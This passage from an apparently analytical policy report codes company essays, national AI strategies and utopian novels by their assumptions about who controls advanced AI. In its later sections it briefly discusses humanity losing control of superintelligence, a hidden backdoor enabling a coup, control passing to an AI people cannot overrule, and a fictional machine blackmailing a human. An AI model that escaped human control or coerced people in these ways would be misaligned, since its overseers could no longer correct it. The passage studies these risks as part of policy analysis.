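America and China both support open models, but for different reasons, because they view the state differently. The White House wants open models "founded on American values" because they could become the standard for businesses and researchers worldwide, which would strengthen America's lead. China's foreign ministry wants cross-border open-source communities because they would make AI easier for poorer countries to obtain.

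While American and Chinese models are both free, a developer in Nairobi might not care that the United States wants to lead in AI and China wants to convene other countries. The difference would matter if publishing weights stopped serving either government's purpose. The United States would have little reason to keep supporting open models once its rivals learned more from them than its allies did. China would find it harder to stop because it has called AI a public good, but nothing in its plan would prevent it from doing so.

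### What earlier strategies had in common

Governments had told much the same story about AI a few years earlier. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) compares 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, most of them published between 2017 and 2020, including official strategies, defence papers and a speech by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Bareis and Katzenbach read all of them closely, grouped the recurring themes and traced how these formed an argument, focusing more on its structure than on particular policies.

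All four governments make much the same argument in their national strategies. They describe AI as a historic force that will arrive whatever anyone does, and warn that a country that fails to adopt it will lose its prosperity and security. Since nobody knows how this will turn out, they argue, the nation needs strong leadership. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this argument is inconsistent, because leaders would have little to decide if AI were really unstoppable.

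The governments hoped to build very different societies. Germany emphasised manufacturing and the values in its constitution. France wanted AI to serve humanity, especially in health and transport, and Macron warned that technology could become a form of control. In its documents, the Trump administration praised free markets and the American worker. China's 2017 plan described systems that would detect changes in a group's psychology early enough to keep society stable.

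Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such visions help bring about the futures they describe, as Barkett argues about the company essays. Bareis and Katzenbach use the term "lock-in" for the difficulty of changing course once a government has spent money and staked its reputation on a vision.

The study's method shows what the documents have in common better than it shows what they achieved. The study does not count how often each theme appears, and it includes no documents from governments that were less enthusiastic about AI. Its expectation of lock-in comes from earlier research on technology, and it did not follow the spending to see whether lock-in happened.

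The common story had changed little by 2025. The White House calls the AI opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose", and Kyle wants Britain to shape the AI revolution "rather than wait to see how it shapes us". If AI is coming anyway, the only open question seems to be which country will lead, not who within that country should control the technology.

In a 2019 HIIG interview, *I miss imaginaries that spell out ideas of AI as a public good*, Katzenbach regretted the lack of such visions. China has since adopted the phrase "public good", although AI Plus retains the 2017 plan's aim of using AI for public security.

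### The codes for the four strategies

The codes for China cover the global plan and AI Plus together, and the codes for Britain cover the plan of January 2025.

| Assumption | United States | China | Britain | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent developer | Left unsaid: companies will choose AI that complements workers | Stated as a condition: the Party must lead throughout | Not needed: companies build data centres and sell to public services for profit | Not coded |
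| Cooperative government, at home | Argued for: the plan keeps to measures "this Administration can deliver" | Stated as a condition: every ministry and province must carry out AI Plus | Argued for: ministers have already begun to reform planning | Not coded |
| Cooperative government, abroad | Argued for: allies gain access to American technology and risk tariffs if they undercut export controls | Stated as a condition: success requires "global solidarity" | Stated as a condition: like-minded countries must share computing power | Not coded |
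| Voluntary redistribution | Left unsaid: "all Americans" will live better, with no tax or payment to ensure it | Stated as a condition: leading countries should help poorer ones | Not needed: public services pass on the gains | Not coded |

This report assigns no codes to India's guidelines and leaves them out of its counts. The foreword and published summaries show that much of the framework is voluntary, but only the full text could show whether the ministry gives reasons to expect companies to comply.

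The first code for China assumes that the Party controls AI. If it assumed that companies did, it would be "not needed", because the state can direct them. The last code for China would be "left unsaid" if it covered only Chinese citizens, who are no more guaranteed a share than Americans are.

Britain's first code would change if it also covered Clifford's hope of influencing the values of future AI. That hope depends on foreign developers listening to Britain, which can offer them sites and contracts but cannot dictate how they train their models.

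The codes for domestic cooperation are the least certain, because they rely on what these governments say about themselves. Clifford asks for a ten-year commitment to invest in computing power, which would have to last through at least one general election, since Britain must hold one at least every five years.

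## Who runs the machines in utopian fiction

Novelists can describe institutions that no ministry would put in a strategy, because they do not need a legislature's approval. Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974), Iain M. Banks's Culture novels (1987 to 2012) and Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003) each describe a society in which nobody grows rich by owning machines, but they differ on who runs them.

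### Bellamy's single national trust

The narrator of Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward*, Julian West, is a rich Bostonian who falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000. His host, Dr Leete, explains how America has changed. According to Jacobin's *Bellamy and Morris's Dueling Utopias* (2025), the book had sold half a million copies by 1891, and its fans formed more than 162 clubs to promote its ideas.

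By Leete's account, the change began with the trusts, the huge business combinations of Bellamy's day. They ruined or absorbed smaller firms, and workers formed unions because one worker meant nothing to such a large employer. The public hated the trusts but could not stop them, since large firms were more efficient. Eventually people let the mergers continue, and early in the twentieth century the nation took over all the remaining capital and became the only employer, which Leete calls "The Great Trust". In a later chapter, Bellamy adds that a "national party" did this by political methods.

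Leete says there was no violence. By his account, public opinion was fully behind the change, and the trusts had already shown that one organisation could direct hundreds of thousands of people. This is a much better explanation of why voters wanted the change than of why the owners gave in. A railway magnate about to lose his railway would have had strong reasons to bribe legislators or hire armed guards, as some American employers did during the strikes of the period.

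Bellamy meant the book as a serious forecast. In a letter to a Boston newspaper, which he printed as a postscript, he defended his view that the new society was only about fifty years away. He pointed out how fast other great changes had come once they began, citing American independence, the unification of Italy and of Germany, and the end of American slavery. These examples are good evidence that politics can move quickly, but all four involved wars, so they count against a peaceful transfer of power.

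### Who commands the industrial army

Nearly everyone in Bellamy's America works for the nation from the age of 21 to 45. Workers choose their trades, and the administration shortens the hours in trades that attract too few volunteers. Every citizen receives the same yearly credit on a pasteboard card, however much they produce. Leete says a person's only claim to this income is "his humanity". But anyone who can work and persistently refuses goes to solitary confinement on bread and water.

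In *Looking Backward*, the President of the United States commands the industrial army. A candidate must have risen from common labourer to head one of its ten departments, and then spent some years out of office. Superiors appoint the lower officers. Retired workers elect the head of each trade and each department, and everyone outside the army votes for the president. Serving workers have no vote because Leete thinks giving them one would be "perilous" to discipline.

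If there were equal numbers of adults at every age from 21 to 80, up to 40% of them would be in the army and unable to vote on who commanded it. The retired electors live on an equal share of whatever the army produces, so they would gain if the workers worked harder, although Leete credits them with a "complete absence of self-interest".

Leete has a better argument about officials. He says human nature has not changed, but an official can no longer profit from misusing power because incomes are equal and nobody is rich enough to pay a bribe. Buchanan would have recognised this as an argument about incentives. But it covers only money, and Leete says elsewhere that people also strive for power and reputation, the rewards that keep his army working. An officer could still promote friends or persecute a worker who complained. The worker could not find another employer. They could go to a judge,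 but a single judge settles most such cases without appeal, and the president appoints the judges.

### Morris's objection

In a review also titled *Looking Backward* (1889), the British designer and socialist William Morris called it dangerous to rely on the trusts to bring about socialism. He expected monopolies to keep breaking up and re-forming as their owners fought over the spoils. He also thought Bellamy had mistaken the machinery of a monopoly for its essence, which is that some people enjoy what others have made and keep the makers from sharing it. He would rather people fought deliberately for equality than waited for economic development to deliver it.

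Morris objected just as strongly to the resulting society, which he described as a huge centralised system "working by a kind of magic for which no one feels himself responsible". He wanted units of administration small enough for every citizen to feel responsible for the details, and he denied that people could hand over the business of life to "an abstraction called the State".

This is a good objection to any plan in which a distant system, human or mechanical, makes everyone's decisions well. Under Morris's alternative, a small district can run its own workshops, but it cannot plan a railway alone, and if its harvest fails it depends on its neighbours' generosity. Morris wrote his own utopia, *News from Nowhere*, partly in reply to Bellamy, who wished in a review that it were "a little more definite" about economics.

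### Why the Minds hold power

Banks's Culture is a civilisation of thirty trillion people who live across the galaxy on ships and artificial worlds, and its most capable AIs are superintelligences called Minds. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, describes the Culture as a liberal utopia with "dark places" and the Minds as governing the worlds where people live. Banks set out the Culture's politics in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), which K. MacLeod posted online at his request.

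The Minds hold power largely because they run everything that people need. A Mind controls its ship much as a brain controls a body, and Banks describes the humans on board as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The largest ships can do at least as much as a large state. On most artificial worlds, an AI called the Hub runs or helps run transport, factories and communications.

Citizens can still vote in referendums. Anyone may propose one on any subject, and every human or machine the result would affect has one vote. A Hub or another machine then usually carries out the decision and monitors it. Passengers on a ship have less say, although Banks writes that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" to suggestions such as a detour to see a supernova. If a Hub quietly ignored a vote, the residents would probably find out only if another Mind told them.

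Banks relies partly on the machines' character to prevent abuse. AIs design new AIs to want to live and to understand things, and to enjoy their own thoughts. He thinks such an AI would find it boring to fill the galaxy with copies of itself. A few AIs turn out badly, and the Culture lets them choose between redesign, a smaller role and exile.

In *Excession* (1996), the Minds also hold one another to account, with little human involvement. A group of them secretly provokes a war against a cruel species, and other Minds uncover the plot. Another ship reads people's thoughts without permission, and its fellow ships shun it. In *The Player of Games*, the novel Amodei cites for the appeal of the Culture's values, a machine working for the Culture blackmails the hero into his mission.

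### Space, scarcity and the freedom to leave

Banks also argues that states and companies would lose control in space. An army can surround a rebellious town, but a self-sufficient ship can leave. A ruler could destroy the ship but would then gain nothing more from it, and killing rebels tends to create new ones. Governments might defeat many such rebellions, but Banks thinks the rebels need to win only once. He expects the people on each ship to share what they have because they need one another to survive, which he sums up as "socialism within, anarchy without".

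The argument for how a ship escapes from a state doesn't cover how a passenger could escape from the ship. Whoever controls the air supply could demand obedience instead of sharing, and the astrobiologist Charles Cockell has warned that settlements in space could favour tyranny for this reason. A ship that has won its freedom could also acquire a new ruler later.

Banks believed that a planned economy could be more productive and more moral than a market, provided that citizens continually helped set its goals. He thought every real planned economy had lacked this participation. The Culture goes further than such an economy, because machines too simple to be conscious do all the drudgery. Abundance there removes many ordinary reasons for conflict, including most reasons to steal. Some people still want to dominate others, and the Culture tries to divert them into elaborate games.

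People may leave the Culture, but anyone who joins another civilisation loses access to the Culture's technology. Contact, the branch that deals with outsiders, makes sure that the emigrant does not arrive with too great an advantage, and it may interfere later.

Groups have a much stronger position. Before a war with a species called the Idirans, ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. Those that voted against fighting declared themselves neutral, and millions of ships still belong to this Peace faction. The right to leave restrains a government far better if people can take their homes, factories and machines with them.

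### *Manna* and its two countries

In the first half of *Manna*, set in the United States, a program called Manna manages the staff of a fast-food restaurant by telling them through headsets what to do next. Robots later replace most workers, and the owners keep the gains. Basic Income News' *Review of Marshall Brain, "Manna"* (2014) describes how America then "warehouses" the people it no longer needs, in humane but highly restricted conditions.

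Ordinary companies cut their wage bills and the government finds a cheap way to house the unemployed, and none of this requires anyone to be especially wicked. Brain in effect carries out the negation test himself by giving two societies similar machines and letting the owners in one of them keep everything.

The other society is the Australia Project. Jake, the unemployed narrator, can move there because his father once bought shares in it. Robots produce what people need, and every resident receives an equal allowance of credits.

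An American called Eric Renson devised the plan. According to a passage from the book quoted in the blog post *The Australia Project* (2006), he came from the open software movement, whose members publish programs for anyone to use and change. Renson tried to fight Manna, decided that this was impossible, and then combined the free software model with robots to design a new kind of society.

The founder of the Australia Project set its basic rules, and people who joined accepted them. The comparison with software leaves it unclear who can change those rules. In a typical free-software project, a few maintainers decide which changes to accept, and anyone who disagrees can copy the code and start a rival version. Residents of the Australia Project could not copy its land and robots as easily, so a dissatisfied minority would have to persuade whoever maintained the rules, or leave.

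Control of the technology matters more once Jake has an implant called Vertebrane, which connects his nervous system to a computer network. In Brain's story, Linda tells him that it "defaults to pass-through mode", which leaves his experience of the world unchanged. Somebody chose that default, and anyone who could change it without his consent would have far more power over him than Manna had over the restaurant staff, because Manna could only give them orders.

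The Australia Project provides for its members, unlike a basic income, which a legislature pays to every citizen. Jake escapes because his father bought shares, and the project gives nothing to an American whose father bought none. The reviewer nevertheless reads the book as a case for a basic income.

### Le Guin's computers with no owner

In *The Dispossessed*, anarchists have lived for about 170 years on Anarres, the barren moon of a rich planet. They have no government, money or private property. Nobody owns the computers in the main city that match people to jobs and send goods where they are needed. An office called Divlab assigns people jobs, which they may refuse. Volunteers chosen by lottery coordinate production for four-year terms, but they cannot give anyone orders.

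Like Morris, the founders of Anarres would have preferred no centre. But they decided that such a poor world needed one, and they knew it would always be a danger.

Power returns through people who have no formal authority. Shevek, a brilliant physicist, can publish only with the help of an older colleague, Sabul, who insists on sharing the credit. Shevek's friend Tirin writes a play that offends people and ends up in an asylum. Another friend, Bedap, argues that the people of Anarres obey public opinion as others obey the police, and that experienced advisers keep their influence long after their terms end. During a famine, work postings separate Shevek from his partner for four years. He is allowed to refuse them but doesn't feel he can while others are starving.

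The computers match people to jobs, but they do not cause any of this. People decide which work is necessary, whose physics is worth printing and who is a nuisance. Common ownership removes one source of power, but not the power that comes from making these decisions.

The American feminist Jo Freeman found something similar in real life at about the same time. In her essay *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, she argued that groups in the women's movement that refused to have leaders had them anyway, and could not remove them because nobody had appointed them.

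Shevek responds by starting his own printing syndicate, which he can do without permission. Few dictatorships would allow this important freedom. But his neighbours treat him as a traitor, so the remedy works only if someone is willing to put up with that.

### How the old owners lose power

Of the four writers, only Bellamy has the owners give up power at home. Banks, Brain and Le Guin send their founders somewhere else. Richard Michaelis recommended much the same thing in *Looking Further Forward*, his 1890 reply to Bellamy. He told Bellamy's followers to try out their ideas on vacant government land, like the religious communists of the Amana colonies in Iowa, before asking the whole country to adopt them.

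A story in which the rebels move away doesn't have to explain why the owners would give up control, but it leaves them in charge of everyone who stays behind. In *The Dispossessed*, the governments of Urras ended a revolution by giving the rebels its moon, Anarres. The rich kept the planet, and Anarres still supplies it with metals. People who wanted to leave a country whose companies controlled the best AI would need their own chips and power stations, or a willing seller.

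The authors also differ in how much of the transition they describe. Le Guin sketches it as history, and Brain has his visitors explain it. Banks admits that the Culture's formation was "a lot less easy" than its later manner suggests and calls the first break with states and companies its most vulnerable moment, but then says the story is too complicated to tell.

In the preface to *Equality* (1897), the sequel he published nine years later, Bellamy wrote that what he had left out of the first book had come to seem much more important than what he had put in. In the sequel, people who refuse to work are no longer put on bread and water; they just have to support themselves without the nation's help.

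Morris gives a long chapter of *News from Nowhere* to the revolution, which involves a massacre, a general strike and a civil war. He is more convincing than Bellamy about how hard owners would fight. But his workers win partly because the economy cannot run without them, and Amodei fears AI will take that leverage away.

### Using a novel as evidence

A novelist has good reasons to leave out much of the politics. Few readers want to read about how a Hub counts votes, and Banks set most of his stories at the edges of the Culture because that is where it meets enemies. Jude Roberts, who interviewed him in 2010, described the Culture books as both "a political platform and an ethical playground". Banks opens his essay by warning readers that the Culture "doesn't really exist".

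The form also favours the society it describes, because a contented resident answers all the visitor's questions. In Bellamy's *Looking Backward*, that resident is Dr Leete, who is retired and so can vote and has no officer to obey. A thirty-year-old miner, still under orders and unable to vote, might have given West a different account. Morris thought the only safe way to read a utopia was as an expression of its author's temperament, and he worried that people would quote Bellamy as an authority on socialism.

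Banks decided that the Culture would survive for nine thousand years, just as he decided who would win in *The Player of Games*, and the Culture has faced only the dangers he thought of. The Amana colonies in Iowa were a real experiment in common ownership, and they gave it up in 1932, less than eighty years after the first settlers arrived. One small religious community is little evidence about a nation, but its members, unlike Banks's characters, could do things nobody had expected.

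Novels are better evidence that an arrangement might fail than that it would work. Le Guin needs only one believable case to show that choosing officials by lot may not prevent informal power, and readers can compare Sabul with people they have worked for. To show that the Minds would stay kind for millennia, Banks would have to rule out every way they might not. Supporters of a handover to AI can use the Culture to show what they hope for, but not how likely it is.

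### The codes for the four works

The codes cover the society each author presents as the better one, so the codes for *Manna* leave out the half set in America. The controllers are Bellamy's officials, Banks's Minds, Brain's founder and Le Guin's coordinators. The last row lists the institutions each author presents as good, in place of policy recommendations.

| Assumption | *Looking Backward*, 1888 | *The Dispossessed*, 1974 | The Culture, 1987–2012 | *Manna*, 2003 |
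|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent developer | Argued for: officials cannot profit from misusing power | Not needed: coordinators serve short terms and cannot give orders | Argued for: designers give Minds a good character, and Minds watch one another | Argued for: the founder comes from a movement that already shares its software |
| Cooperative government, at home | Argued for: the trusts teach voters that national ownership would work | Not needed: there is no government | Not needed: there is no separate state, and almost no law | Not needed: members build the society privately |
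| Cooperative government, abroad | Argued for: a nation that refused to trade would harm itself most | Argued for: Urras gets metals by leaving Anarres alone | Not needed: the Culture can defend itself | Not needed: the project requires no treaty |
| Voluntary redistribution | Not needed: the nation pays everyone the same | Argued for: upbringing and public opinion make people share | Argued for: sharing costs almost nothing when nothing is scarce | Stated as a condition: the plan gives every member an equal share |
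| Institutions held up as good | National ownership, equal incomes, compulsory service | Common ownership, voluntary work, officials chosen by lot | Abundance for all, referendums, administration by AI | Shared ownership of robots, an equal allowance |

Le Guin's first code was the hardest to decide. A selfish coordinator could not destroy Anarres, but people like Sabul undermine its promise that nobody will have power over anyone else. If that promise is part of the future she describes, the code would be "stated as a condition", because she makes the promise depend on people continuing to resist.

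Brain's two codes for government depend on Australia leaving the project alone and America letting Jake go. Both codes would change if either government saw the project as a threat.

Domestic government is coded "not needed" for the Culture and Anarres only because something else does the work of governing, mostly the Minds in the Culture and neighbours' disapproval on Anarres.

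## How often each assumption appears and which policies go with it

Eighteen of the twenty documents have four codes each, *AI Pathways* has two of its four, and India's guidelines have none, which makes 74 codes in all. The last column shows which documents depend on a benevolent developer, on cooperative governments (at home, abroad or both) and on voluntary redistribution.

| Document | Benevolent developer | Government at home | Governments abroad | Voluntary redistribution | All three? |
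|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | Stated | Argued for | Argued for | Stated | Yes |
| Amodei, 2026 | Argued for | Argued for | Stated | Argued for | Yes |
| Altman, 2021 | Not needed | Stated | Not needed | Not needed | No |
| Altman, 2024 | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Stated | Argued for | Stated | Stated | Yes |
| Zuckerberg, 2025 | Stated | Unsaid | Unsaid | Not needed | No |
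| Suleyman, 2025 | Stated | Stated | Stated | Unsaid | Yes |
| *AI 2040: Plan A*, 2026 | Argued for | Stated | Argued for | Stated | Yes |
| Positive AI Economic Futures, 2021 | Stated | Stated | Stated | Not needed | No |
| Worldbuilding contest, 2022 | Argued for | Stated | Stated | Stated | Yes |
| *AI Pathways*, 2025 | Not needed | Stated | Not coded | Not coded | No |
| Openness workshop, 2026 | Not needed | Stated | Stated | Unsaid | No |
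| United States, 2025 | Unsaid | Argued for | Argued for | Unsaid | Yes |
| China, 2025 | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Yes |
| Britain, 2025 | Not needed | Argued for | Stated | Not needed | No |
| India, 2025 | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |
| *Looking Backward*, 1888 | Argued for | Argued for | Argued for | Not needed | No |
| *The Dispossessed*, 1974 | Not needed | Not needed | Argued for | Argued for | No |
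| The Culture, 1987–2012 | Argued for | Not needed | Not needed | Argued for | No |
| *Manna*, 2003 | Argued for | Not needed | Not needed | Stated | No |

Nine of the nineteen depend on all three assumptions, and each of those nine needs governments to cooperate both at home and abroad.

| Assumption | Unsaid | Stated | Argued for | Not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent developer | 2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
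| Cooperative government, at home | 2 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Cooperative government, abroad | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Voluntary redistribution | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 28 | 20 | 16 |

The kinds of document differ a good deal.

| Kind of document | Unsaid | Stated | Argued for | Not needed | Depend on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company texts | 7 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Scenario plan | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 of 1 |
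| Workshops | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 1 of 4 |
| National strategies | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Fiction | 0 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 0 of 4 |

### Named but not defended

Authors usually mention what their future depends on. Only 10 of the 58 codes that mark a dependence are "left unsaid", and four of those come from one short essay, Altman's *The Intelligence Age*. Most authors don't give a reason to expect the condition to hold. Outside fiction, they give one for 12 of 49 dependences.

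The documents depend on government more often than on anything else, including the goodwill of AI companies. All 15 coded nonfiction documents need a cooperative government at home, but only five give reasons to expect one. The three works that don't need one are novels whose founders have moved elsewhere.

Fourteen documents depend on a benevolent controller. Six give reasons to trust one, but in five of these the controller is fictional, like Bellamy's officials, or does not exist yet, like the AI in Plan A. The sixth, Amodei's 2026 essay, gives reasons to trust a real company, of which he is the chief executive.

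Voluntary redistribution is the assumption most likely to go unstated, as it does in 4 of the 13 documents that need it. Phrases such as "shared prosperity" probably make it easy to miss, because they describe the result of sharing but not who does it.

### The close calls

The count of nine depends on six close calls. Amodei's 2026 essay, OpenAI's paper and Plan A would no longer need voluntary redistribution if all the sharing came through taxes or dividends. China's strategy would no longer need a benevolent controller if companies counted as the controller. Those four changes would lower the count to five, while deciding the close calls on *The Dispossessed* and *Manna* differently would raise it to eleven. None of these changes would remove a non-fiction author's dependence on government at home, so that finding is much more secure.

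The first column includes controllers as different as a company, a ruling party and a spaceship's Mind. Each can be benevolent, but evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

### Which recommendations go with which assumptions

Most of the main recommendations fall into six groups. A seventh group, building more AI and getting it to more people, covers several documents that fit none of the six. A document can appear in more than one row. The table groups novels by the institutions they present as good, and it omits the Culture because machines do most of the governing there.

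| Recommendation | Documents | Assumption it leans on most | Codes for that assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a lead | Amodei 2024, Amodei 2026, United States | Benevolent developer | 1 unsaid, 1 stated, 1 argued for |
| License or inspect developers | Amodei 2026, OpenAI 2026, Plan A, China | Government at home | 2 stated, 2 argued for |
| Sign an international agreement | Plan A, China, Positive AI Economic Futures, contest | Governments abroad | 3 stated, 1 argued for |
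| Tax and pay dividends | Altman 2021, Amodei 2026, OpenAI 2026, Plan A, Positive AI Economic Futures | Government at home | 3 stated, 2 argued for |
| Spread ownership | Altman 2021, OpenAI 2026, openness workshop, *Looking Backward*, *The Dispossessed*, *Manna* | Government at home | 2 stated, 2 argued for, 2 not needed |
| Break up or limit firms | Positive AI Economic Futures, *AI Pathways*, openness workshop | Government at home | 3 stated |
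| Build more and widen access | Altman 2024, Zuckerberg, Suleyman, United States, Britain | Benevolent developer | 2 unsaid, 2 stated, 1 not needed |

The "build more" group accounts for nine of the ten "unsaid" codes. An author who thinks the problem is too little AI can argue for more chips and fewer obstacles without discussing who controls the technology. But the group was formed partly in hindsight, from documents that did not fit elsewhere, and two of the five are very short.

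Three documents recommend breaking up firms or limiting their size, and all three are from workshops rather than companies. All three rely on governments to act without giving any reason to expect it, which suggests that people who distrust AI companies can trust legislators as much as company leaders trust themselves.

All four documents in the "license or inspect" row recommend regulation but still depend on a benevolent controller. Amodei starts with disclosure, OpenAI leaves audits for some future date, China's inspectors answer to the Party, and under Plan A, control eventually passes to an AI that people may be unable to overrule.

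Taxes replace goodwill more effectively, but only within a country's borders. Of the five documents that recommend taxes, only Altman's 2021 essay and Positive AI Economic Futures avoid voluntary redistribution altogether.

The assumptions also affect one another. In a blog post on Plan A, Buteau calls coordination between America and China the plan's biggest assumption. He argues that the Citizen's Dividend helps sustain the agreement, because political support would collapse if the public bore the disruption while a few firms took the gains.

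### Reversing the assumption behind the wealth fund

Changing one assumption can greatly change a policy, as with OpenAI's public wealth fund. OpenAI wants policymakers and AI companies to work out together how to provide the fund's initial money, which assumes that the companies will agree to contribute a substantial amount.

If they instead gave only what the law requires, they would attend the meetings and offer a small sum, and the fund would pay citizens a few dollars a year. To pay more, the fund would need a compulsory source of money, such as a law making AI companies hand over shares.

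Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed something closer to this. According to Fortune, he wants the government to hold a stake in AI companies and pay people $1,000 a year from it. Paying 250 million adults would cost $250 billion a year, which would require a $6.25 trillion fund if it paid out 4% of its value annually.

The share levy from Altman's 2021 essay could build such a fund. If companies gave the fund new shares worth 2.5% of their value every year and it kept them, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years. To cover the payment, those companies would together have to be worth about $28 trillion. Amodei imagines AI companies, chip makers and related businesses reaching about $30 trillion, so the payment is possible only if the industry grows roughly as much as he expects.

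The replacement policy doesn't depend on companies' generosity, but it depends much more on Congress, which would have to pass the levy and defend it for a decade. It might also depend on other governments. A reader commented under OpenAI's list of proposals, crediting a bot, that countries compete for AI investment, so a country that taxes AI capital heavily will lose investment to one that doesn't. Altman's levy would partly avoid this problem because it would apply to a company's American revenue even if the company moved abroad.

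If Congress would not cooperate either, the best remaining policy might be to enforce existing competition law. That requires no new vote, and in the United States private companies can bring antitrust cases if officials won't. But the courts would be trying to stop a few firms from dominating AI, which is a different aim from paying everyone a share of what those firms earn.

### Interests and genre

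An author may choose a policy first and then adopt an assumption that supports it. The three documents that recommend keeping a lead in AI all come from the United States, which is currently ahead. Salvaggio reads OpenAI's industrial policy paper partly as the work of a company under pressure from competitors and an upcoming share sale.

Self-interest does not explain all of these proposals, however. Altman's 2021 levy would have taken shares from investors like his own, and Plan A, written by Americans, calls for the United States to give up its lead. OpenAI and Anthropic both became far more valuable, yet their leaders' proposals moved in opposite directions. OpenAI's became less binding than Altman's original plan, while Amodei added taxes and legal duties he had not proposed in 2024.

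Genre explains more of the pattern in the codes. Novelists argue for eight of the nine dependences in their books, probably because readers stop believing in a society if nobody explains how it works. They also have hundreds of pages for the argument and can invent the evidence. Nine of the eleven dependences in the workshops are "stated as a condition", as we would expect when organisers give participants a list of conditions or ask them to describe what they want.

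Shorter texts also tend to leave more assumptions unsaid. The two shortest company texts, by Altman and Zuckerberg, account for six of the seven unsaid codes in that group, while Amodei's far longer 2024 essay has none. But the White House plan leaves two assumptions unsaid despite its length.

### What changed after ChatGPT

The date of a text also seems to matter. Among the company texts, Altman's 2021 essay has no unsaid codes. The four from 2024 and 2025 have seven out of sixteen, and the two from 2026 have none out of eight.

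Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, found a related change in 14 texts by seven AI executives and investors, published between 2017 and 2025. Pérez-Urbina looked for excessive trust in technology as a solution to social problems, labelling individual sentences, giving some labels double weight, and adjusting the totals for text length. The adherence score is the points for this trust minus the points against it. The balance score is the smaller side's share of all the points. A text with 10 points for and 5 against would score 5 for adherence and one-third for balance.

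Ten of the 14 texts combined a near-utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. This may help explain why authors leave out who controls the technology, because if it brings progress by itself, it hardly matters who is in charge of it. In 13 texts the author admitted some risk, then managed it, justified it or played it down, often by proposing more technology. The exception was a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who admitted none.

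Five of the seven authors became more favourable to technology over time, and the most extreme scores in both directions came from late 2023 onwards, after ChatGPT's release. Pérez-Urbina suggests that commercial competition, rivalry with China and a reaction against earlier talk of safety all contributed. The study's texts were collected in March 2025, so it cannot show whether the change lasted. The codes for 2026 suggest that company leaders have started to discuss control again, although two long policy texts are weak evidence of a trend.

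Two of the 14 texts are also among the twenty documents here. Pérez-Urbina scored *The Intelligence Age* as strongly and one-sidedly favourable to technology, but classed *Machines of Loving Grace* as "benign techno-optimism" because Amodei tempers his hopes with doubts and non-technological solutions. The essays differ in the same way in the codes here, where Altman leaves all four assumptions unstated and Amodei leaves none. Barkett found the same rhetorical operations in both essays, but may have missed how differently they treat the conditions for success.

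Altman's other text in the study, *Who will control the future of AI?*, also from 2024, was only moderately favourable to technology. He had clearly thought about control that year, so the topic's absence from *The Intelligence Age* is better evidence of his aims for that essay than of his beliefs. Pérez-Urbina similarly warns that an author's scores can change with the audience. The weights are also a matter of judgement, and the study excluded texts under 750 words, which would have ruled out Zuckerberg's essay.

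### What authors expect AI to do

Authors who distrust the same actor can still recommend opposite policies. Amodei and the AI Futures Project both expect China to pursue its own interests, but Amodei wants to stay ahead of it and the AI Futures Project wants an agreement with it.

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, helps explain why. It sorts experts by what they expect advanced AI to do.

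- The dominance doctrine holds that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to overpower everyone else.
- The extinction doctrine holds that humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence, and will die out or permanently lose its power.
- The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much human work without overturning the economy or the system of states.

People who hold the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about how fast AI will improve, but disagree about whether its operators can keep it under control. A lead is worth having if they can. Otherwise, winning the race doesn't help and an agreement to slow down makes more sense. Under the replacement doctrine, neither a lead nor a slowdown is urgent, and governments can concentrate on taxes, training and competition.

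These expectations probably explain the choice between a lead and a treaty better than trust in governments does. But Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between doctrines. Amodei's coalition fits the dominance doctrine, yet they also list his estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, which includes catastrophes caused by deliberate misuse. Amadori and colleagues work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI safety company, so they have a stake in how readers see the alternatives.

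The doctrines also show a limit of the negation test, which replaces a benevolent developer with an ordinary company that obeys the law. That substitution fits the replacement doctrine but not the dominance doctrine. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever controlled a superintelligence could ignore courts and elections, and even one engineer with a hidden way into the system might be able to stage a coup. Tax and competition law would not restrain such a controller. The four non-fiction documents coded "not needed" for a benevolent developer would then depend on one, and the total would rise from 14 of 19 to 18.

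### How a story narrows the choice of policy

An assumption can also influence policy by making the alternatives look pointless. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three manifestos in *The Stories We Govern By*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction, wants a global "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen wants markets to develop AI with as little interference as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms, wants communities to direct research and be able to refuse harmful systems.

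Each manifesto presents the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt its remedy. Gradual regulation looks like a waste of time to readers who believe extinction is otherwise certain, and like sabotage to those who believe only markets bring progress. Both groups have ruled out most policies before comparing their drawbacks.

The twenty documents contain similar reasoning. Amodei argues that authoritarian countries would keep building AI if democracies stopped, which makes staying ahead the obvious choice. The contest's organisers told entrants that three powers had stayed in balance, so no entrant had to consider what a country should do with a lead.

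Oldenburg and Papyshev examine only one text from each group, and manifestos are meant to insist on their own remedies, so other writers in those groups may be more flexible. They also say they do not explain how such ideas reach policymakers. As an alternative, they recommend judging policies by their observed results and adjusting them. For example, a government could test the assumption about developers by renewing export controls only if American companies had used the extra time to make AI safer.

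None of the twenty authors makes refusing to build advanced AI a main recommendation. This is weak evidence about whether refusal is a good policy, because the comparison only includes documents that describe a good future with advanced AI.

### Visions that skip the transition

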